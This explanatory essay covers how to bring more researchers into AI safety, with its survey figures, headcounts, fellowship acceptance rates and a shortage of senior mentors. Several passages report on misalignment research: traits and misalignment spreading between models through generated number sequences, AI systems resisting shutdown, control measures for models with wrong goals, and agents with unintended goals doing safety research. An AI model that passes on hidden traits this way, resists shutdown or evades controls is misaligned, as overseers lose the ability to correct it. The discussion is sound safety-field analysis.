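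The British government has tried to bring more researchers into AI safety. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a programme at ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, explores whether scientific models of the world, combined with mathematical proofs, could guarantee that an AI system is safe. Mathematicians can contribute without first becoming machine learning engineers. The UK AI Security Institute, also part of the government, funds outside research through its Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, argued that the field needs more independent ideas and expertise. The institute also held a conference in London that deliberately mixed people experienced in alignment with newcomers, and Irving said afterwards that he hoped it had led to some new lines of research. A better test of the conference would be how many of the newcomers are still working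 on alignment two years later.

Tsimerman now has an institute of his own. On 8 September 2026 he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for putting numbers on AI risks, according to Murad Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. His co-founder is Andrew Critch, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Allyn Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that it is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and that its first research semester begins in January. (Jackson writes that Tsimerman founded it instead of joining OpenAI, while Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* has him doing both.)

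Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million. Under Colbourn's plan, that would have paid two people for a year. The institute is still looking for more money, and $10 million may not cover all the theorists it wants, but it clearly aims to hire a larger number of able people at ordinary salaries. It also offers recruits colleagues from their own disciplines and a programme led by somebody they already respect, neither of which P. could have offered by email.

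### Why people don't tell their friends

Nearly everyone who discussed approaching Tao agreed that a friend or colleague would do better than a stranger. Turner had come to a similar view about persuading researchers in general. Yet people who accept the argument often avoid raising it with the most talented people they know.

One former researcher at a large technology company recalled that colleagues there socially punished talk of alignment unless it bore on the team's immediate work. The team was using AI to improve medical diagnosis and believed it was saving lives. Someone who kept bringing up the end of the world would have distracted them and implied that their own work was part of the problem. The researcher compared such a person to a colleague who keeps turning meetings towards a social cause. The cause may be important, but the others soon want to get back to the task. In some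 circles, an interest in alignment also marked a person as one of those LessWrong people and led others to make assumptions about their politics.

With friends, the problem is more often awkwardness. One young alignment enthusiast knew brilliant mathematics students, olympiad contestants and programmers, but saw many of them only once or twice a year. Trying to recruit them then felt artificial and might have damaged the friendship. Most had just committed to a doctorate, a start-up or a trading firm and did not want to reconsider. The traders seemed the most likely to switch later, since they liked the challenge of their work but wanted something more fulfilling. The enthusiast would have tried more often if they could have made the case in under an hour without looking like a crank.

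These fears have some basis. Another person raised the subject with physicists whenever the chance came up, and the only ones who took steps towards alignment already had some connection to effective altruism or LessWrong. Others found the argument too hypothetical, or found it worrying but preferred physics. A few already expected climate change to kill everyone and didn't want to think about a second catastrophe. The person who raised the subject suspected that some of the physicists were only being polite.

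These few anecdotes date from around 2022 and come from people who had thought about recruiting and felt bad about not doing more of it. If they are typical, they help explain how an able person could have several friends who know the argument and never hear it from any of them. People raise it only with those who already seem open to it, so it keeps circulating among similar people, and everyone else hears it mainly from journalists and films.

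Embarrassment is probably less of an obstacle to discussing extinction risk than it was. Since September 2026, a mathematician who brings it up at lunch has been able to mention a letter from Fellows of the Royal Society and ask what colleagues think of it, rather than having to vouch for the idea alone, as in 2022. This may not help much inside companies that make AI, where raising the subject still implies criticism of colleagues' work, and it doesn't help people who are embarrassed to recruit their friends to any cause.

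### Students

The best evidence that ideas can fail to reach students who would agree with them comes from effective altruism. In a survey of New York University students that Caviola, Morrissey and Lewis published in 2022, most of those who strongly agreed with the movement's ideas had never heard of it. If the same were true of AI risk, many students who could become safety researchers would not have heard the arguments for it.

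The comparison with effective altruism is weaker than it looks, because effective altruism rests largely on values, such as wanting to help as many people as possible, which a student can hold before hearing of the movement. The case for existential risk from AI rests on claims about how machines will behave. A student who has never encountered those claims doesn't already agree with them, and might reject them. Effective altruism was also fairly obscure in 2022, whereas AI and extinction are now in the news, so many fewer students can be wholly unaware of the danger. Sympathy with either set of ideas also doesn't show that a student would choose a career because of it.

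In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. This survey is closer to the subject, but it doesn't show how widely students know the arguments, because it used a prompted question and Harvard undergraduates are a small and unusual group.

A more useful survey would first ask students in mathematics, computing and physics, without prompting, what they think are the greatest dangers to humanity. It would then ask why an AI system might resist being switched off, and grade their answers. After that, it would present the argument properly and ask whether they found it sound. Students who could not explain the argument beforehand but accepted it afterwards would be the unreached group that recruiters hope exists. The researchers would still need to return a year later and count how many had taken a course or applied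 for a research post.

Even good figures from 2024 or 2025 might mislead now, because the careers that compete with safety research have changed. A gifted student who chose pure mathematics in 2022 could expect decades of open problems. Tao fears that AI will solve problems young mathematicians have already spent years on. If AI solves many of the open problems first, some of those students will look for other work, whether or not they have learned anything new about the danger from AI. Some may turn to safety research, and others may join the companies that build these AI systems.

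## Whether awareness is what limits the number of safety researchers

About 600 people were doing technical safety research full time in September 2025, twice as many as three years earlier. The best-known training programmes reject more than nine applicants in ten, so telling more people about the field might only produce more rejections. But many applicants are early in their careers, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about whether the field lacks experienced or exceptional people who have never considered it.

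### Counting the researchers

The figure of 600 comes from a list of organisations that do technical safety research, with an estimate of how many full-time staff, or the part-time equivalent, each has doing that research. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an intuitive guess for each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The estimates add up to 620 people at 68 active organisations. Another 500 or so people worked in AI policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles.

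The total is probably too low. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. A reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 people there, compared with the list's 10. The same person pointed out that the list leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who do safety research without calling it that. But one version of the list also overcounted by including the same organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

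Another reader noticed that the new list had also raised the figures for past years, perhaps because the compiler had found people missed in earlier counts. If later lists raise the figures by as much again, the current total is 50 to 100 per cent too low. But part of the revision came from a change of method. The compiler now assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of safety staff, and so credits DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early figures too high and the estimated growth of 21 per cent a year too low. The true total in 2025 could plausibly be around 1,000.

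*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, asks for a reliable count for 2026 and cites nothing later than 2023 as a high-quality estimate. If the field kept growing at 21 to 26 per cent a year, the 620 would have become about 750 to 780 by the autumn of 2026. Nobody knows how many people the problem needs. (The compiler's own examples of technical achievements range from the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, to the law of gravitation, which took one.)

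### How many work on superintelligence

The number of safety researchers is much smaller if it includes only people trying to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than humans. *PSA*, a post by two people in AI safety, argues that almost nobody does this directly. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working alone. In the post's view, most of the field does indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy, and designing controls that would hold even if a model had the wrong goals. The two writers don't work on alignment either, and they later called the post's original title unnecessarily provocative.

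They give no total, but the 2025 list can be used to make a rough estimate. It includes four people at the Alignment Research Center and eight at active groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to pursue a goal, who together make up 2 per cent of the 620. MIRI would have added another ten, but its technical research is listed as having ended in 2024. Including the people at DeepMind and those working alone, the strict total is probably a few dozen.

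A commenter replied that a few hundred people do what the commenter would call direct alignment work, including research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, how training generalises to new situations, and what happens inside a network. Few people expect such methods to work for arbitrarily capable systems. But developers may only need to align systems slightly more capable than people, and could then use those systems to help align the next ones. The commenter also thought that building deliberately misaligned models to study might be the best way to work on alignment, because a problem is easier to fix when you have good examples of it. This view doesn't come from a dislike of theory, since the commenter rates the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work very highly.

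Other commenters doubted that lessons from current models would carry over, since people trying to align today's systems will tend to choose methods that work only because those systems are weak. One argued that the decisive experiment would require building the AI that kills us, so theory is the better bet despite the poor record of theory without experiments. Commenters also argued at length about whether relativity and the atomic bomb were exceptions to the claim that new sciences usually start with trial and error and develop theories later. This history doesn't settle much about AI, where a mistake could be fatal in a way that a wrong theory of gravity was not.

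The strict definition is also hard to apply consistently. It includes some of DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, but a commenter pointed out that debate is clearly not a method for systems of unlimited capability. If debate counts, it's unclear why similar work elsewhere doesn't.

How much one more recruit adds depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If only the few dozen are doing useful work, one able newcomer would be a noticeable addition, as Yudkowsky's view implies. If the several hundred count, the field can use many good engineers, and the people it lacks are less rare.

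### The ways in

Turner and Soares found the argument on LessWrong and went more or less straight into research. Today, newcomers can work up to it through a series of programmes, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides into four stages. The first is open to anyone and includes reading groups, university clubs, weekend hackathons and advice from careers organisations such as 80,000 Hours. The second consists of introductory courses, especially those run by the training organisation BlueDot. In the third, people do a first research project with a mentor, often part time. One such programme, SPAR, takes about 300 people a round. The fourth consists of competitive full-time fellowships such as MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which lead to jobs at labs, non-profits and government institutes.

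Most of the route into AI safety research lies outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. One result is that a doctoral student in an ordinary department may not know this route exists, though in most sciences such a student would already be on the standard route into the field.

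Frontier companies have two kinds of safety job, according to interviews in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Researchers test new ideas, while engineers build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill the engineering posts largely from their existing staff, so filling them depends mainly on whether people already at the company know and care about the problem.

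Some people may become safety researchers without learning the arguments for existential risk. A critic of MATS claimed that by the end of the programme half the participants couldn't say why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS organiser disagreed, but accepted that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, and that more and more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research. The organiser considered this an improvement. Neither offered measurements. If the critic is even partly right, the field is recruiting some people through interesting work and good jobs, much as Muehlhauser once hoped to do with open problems, and those people are persuaded by the arguments later or not at all.

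In one recent attempt to recruit strangers to AI safety, few of the people reached are known to have applied for a course. On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, asking people who had lost technology jobs to consider AI safety. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that by 2 June, with the help of an advertising grant from BlueDot, the post had appeared on screens 118,000 times and 2,200 people had opened it. Twenty-seven people had booked or made calls within a day. According to a comment under the report, BlueDot had so far received five applications for an introductory course that credited the post, or one for every 440 people who opened it. Others may have applied later or forgotten to mention the post, but the rate is low for an appeal to people who had unusually little to lose by changing careers.

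### Applicants and places

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, gives fellows about three months of research with a mentor. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, about 120 of the 2,210 applicants for summer 2026 (5.4 per cent) received offers. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted a third of applicants.

| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Applicants at doctoral level |
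| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1,184 | 20% |
| 7 | 878 | 24% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% |

The fall in the last row may not be real. The recorded education levels for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, compared with about 100 per cent for the other cohorts, so the missing quarter could include many people with doctorates.

Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, estimates its acceptance rate at about 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and says that rates of 1 to 5 per cent are common. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many programmes' rates below 3 per cent, though this comes from its author's unpublished research. A commenter on Pivotal's post guesses that rates have been fairly steady for about two years because the number of places has grown along with interest.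 Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

These acceptance rates make the surplus of people look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, every programme has 50 places, and nobody gets two offers. Each programme accepts 5 per cent of its applicants, but a quarter of the people get a place. Many people also reapply after a rejection. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied to it before.

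The Anthropic Fellows Program is the closest thing to a direct route into a lab. Its announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, reports that over 80 per cent of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40 per cent joined Anthropic full time. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misalignment can spread in the same way. A good programmer could do this useful work without having read Bostrom's arguments about AI risk. However, not all of the programme's places are for safety research. *Apply Today* (2026), a USC Viterbi careers notice for the cohort starting in January 2027, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems alongside AI safety.

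*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, which is three to four times the size of the technical field as counted in 2025. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If other programmes did as well, the field would gain at least 1,500 people a year, but available counts show it gaining about 100. The counts miss people, some fellows do several programmes in a row, and short or remote programmes probably place far fewer of their fellows than MATS does. Even so, unless hiring has sped up enormously, most of the 2026 fellows will not be in technical safety jobs in 2027.

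Rejection can also drive people away. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying to his university club's introductory course, was rejected, lost interest and took up ordinary machine learning work. This is only one case, but in the chain formula he would count as someone who had heard the arguments, accepted them and tried to move into safety work, and he left because he didn't get a place on a beginners' course.

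Better rejection letters might keep some of these people in the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is discouraging for anyone who has already taken its courses. Applicants who were nearly accepted often get the same letter as other rejected applicants. A few programmes do better, including one that has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant.

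### Junior surplus, senior shortage

In the 23 interviews from late 2025, the main complaint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need very little of it. They cannot risk a bad hire, and they trust a recommendation from someone they know more than they trust a candidate's publications. Talented people without such a recommendation are therefore at a disadvantage, even if they accept the argument for AI existential risk and have done good work.

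MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If three-quarters of the fellows stay in the field, each mentor accounts for about 0.9 new researchers per round, although some of those researchers would have entered the field anyway. On those figures, a recruit who can mentor is worth much more than one who needs a mentor.

There may be no simple shortage of people willing to mentor, though. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. A programme that rejects 97 per cent of applicants and still has empty places is short of people it considers good enough, rather than places.

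A programme could be wrong about the applicants it rejects. Reviewers faced with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best hiring tests predict performance only moderately well. A programme could check its decisions by giving a few places by lottery to applicants it narrowly rejected. If their research a year later was as good as the other participants', the programme had set its cutoff in the wrong place. If it was clearly worse, the shortage of able people is real.

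Experienced people from other professions have begun trying to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 of them, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and with seven people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. Several interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals well outside the existing community, so greater awareness does seem to bring in candidates. But they can then have trouble getting hired. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stay empty for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested whether candidates knew the community's vocabulary and had been to its events, more than whether they could do the job.

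Organisations also complained that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs, and that some with impressive records did badly in work trials. Most of the candidates had responded to an earlier article about problems with hiring, so people with bad experiences are probably over-represented. The candidates came from law, government, communications and other professions as well as technology, and many were not looking for research jobs. Their difficulties are still relevant, because a good head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers. Funding has a similar bottleneck, because only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

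Pay may keep established researchers out of safety research. MATS offers fellows $19,200 plus free housing and food, which is generous for a student but not for someone with a senior job in industry. Machine learning jobs at the large companies are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, and many involve making models more capable. Some safety jobs are at the same companies, so money is more of an obstacle to joining a university group or a non-profit than to doing safety research in general.

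There is a good case that, at least for beginners, the tightest limits come after people hear the argument. The case is much weaker for the people Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had in mind. Two thousand graduates applying is not evidence that the field has reached everyone who could lead a research group, and someone who could lead one may never see an application form. Senior people can also create places for others. Soon after announcing his move into safety, Tsimerman launched an institute that is hiring dozens of theorists. Hearing the argument may therefore matter most for people who could supervise others. But they would be giving up their current research, students and salaries, and many of them heard about the risk long ago.

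### An estimate from the chain

A rough calculation suggests that raising awareness may not, on its own, add many safety researchers. Some 165,226 people have posted AI papers to arXiv, the online archive from which O'Donovan and colleagues drew their survey sample. In Gates's interviews, 59 per cent of AI researchers had not heard of alignment. If the same share applies to the arXiv group, about 97,000 of them have not heard of it. Thirteen of the 55 interviewees who answered were potentially interested in working on alignment, and at that rate about 23,000 of the 97,000 would be interested if somebody told them about it. If 1 per cent of those proved able and found a place, the field would gain about 230 researchers, or 23 if only 0.1 per cent did.

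Both of Gates's rates are from early 2022. The share who have not heard of alignment has certainly fallen since, perhaps to 10 per cent or less. Gates's choice of whom to ask biased the share who would be interested upwards, and the true figure may have been as low as 13 per cent. The last rate is an assumption.

| Not heard of alignment | Interested if told | Interested people | Gain at 1% | Gain at 0.1% |
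| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59% | 24% | 23,000 | 230 | 23 |
| 59% | 13% | 13,000 | 130 | 13 |
| 10% | 24% | 3,900 | 39 | 4 |
| 10% | 13% | 2,200 | 22 | 2 |

The result depends most on the assumed rate at which interested researchers enter the field. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 per cent divides every estimate by ten. Replacing the 2022 awareness figure with a guess for today divides them by about six, and correcting for bias in the interest figure divides them by less than two. Nobody has measured the rate, but fellowship figures suggest how many interested researchers would have to apply to produce it. MATS accepts about 5 per cent of applicants and three-quarters of its alumni stay in the field, so about 4 per cent of applicants end up there. The overall rate would then be 1 per cent if a quarter of interested researchers applied, and 0.1 per cent if one in forty did. Given what happened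 on LinkedIn, one in forty doesn't seem pessimistic.

A gain of 230 researchers would be worth having, at roughly two years' growth at the recent pace, while a gain of 23 is under three months' growth. The calculation leaves out mathematicians, physicists, students and engineers who don't publish, so the real pool is larger. It also counts anyone who has heard of alignment as reached. If reaching someone means explaining the argument properly, far more than 10 per cent are still unreached, but many of them have heard enough to look further if they wanted to.

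There is a more basic problem with multiplying. The formula treats finding a place as a fixed probability, but when the number of places is fixed, more applicants just lower everyone's chances:

> new researchers = suitable applicants or available places, whichever is smaller

If a quarter of the 23,000 applied to MATS for the same 120 places, there would be nearly 8,000 applicants and the acceptance rate would fall to 1.5 per cent. The field would gain no extra fellows, but the fellows would be better. If ability follows a bell curve and the newcomers are as good as the current applicants, the average score of those accepted would rise from about 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, average ability would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That benefit would be modest unless a few researchers do most of the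 important work, in which case it would be large.

### Automated research

AI systems may soon do much of the work that junior recruits would have done. In the late 2025 interviews, some teams at frontier companies said that AI had completely changed how they work over three years, and that agents now build entire features. Senior engineers got more out of these agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors tended to accept it and had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more who can decide what is worth investigating. The field is changing fast, and nobody has formally checked how accurate similar predictions from 2024 were.

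Anthropic went further in the title of an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Even if that is right, someone has to notice the failure first and be able to tell whether the fix worked. Thousands of agents could replace a great many ordinary researchers on problems where people can do both, but on problems where nobody can check the answer, they could produce thousands of plausible papers that nobody knows how to judge. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about spending another billion dollars on human researchers.

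Automated safety research has a further difficulty that most automated research doesn't, because an agent with goals its designers didn't intend may be a poor choice for working out how to find and remove such goals. Many researchers now try to align current models well enough that those models can help align the next generation, and hope this will keep working up to superintelligence. That plan needs people who can recognise bad work by a system that may be better at research than they are.

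If automation goes as the interviewees expected, it will worsen both the surplus of beginners and the shortage of people with good judgement. A senior researcher with reliable agents might get more done by directing them than by supervising a fellow, but then fewer juniors would gain the experience they need to become senior researchers. Automation could also make recruitment too slow. A student who first hears the argument in late 2026 might need a year or two to complete a course, a mentored project and a fellowship, and could finish just as organisations stop hiring for the job those programmes prepare people for.
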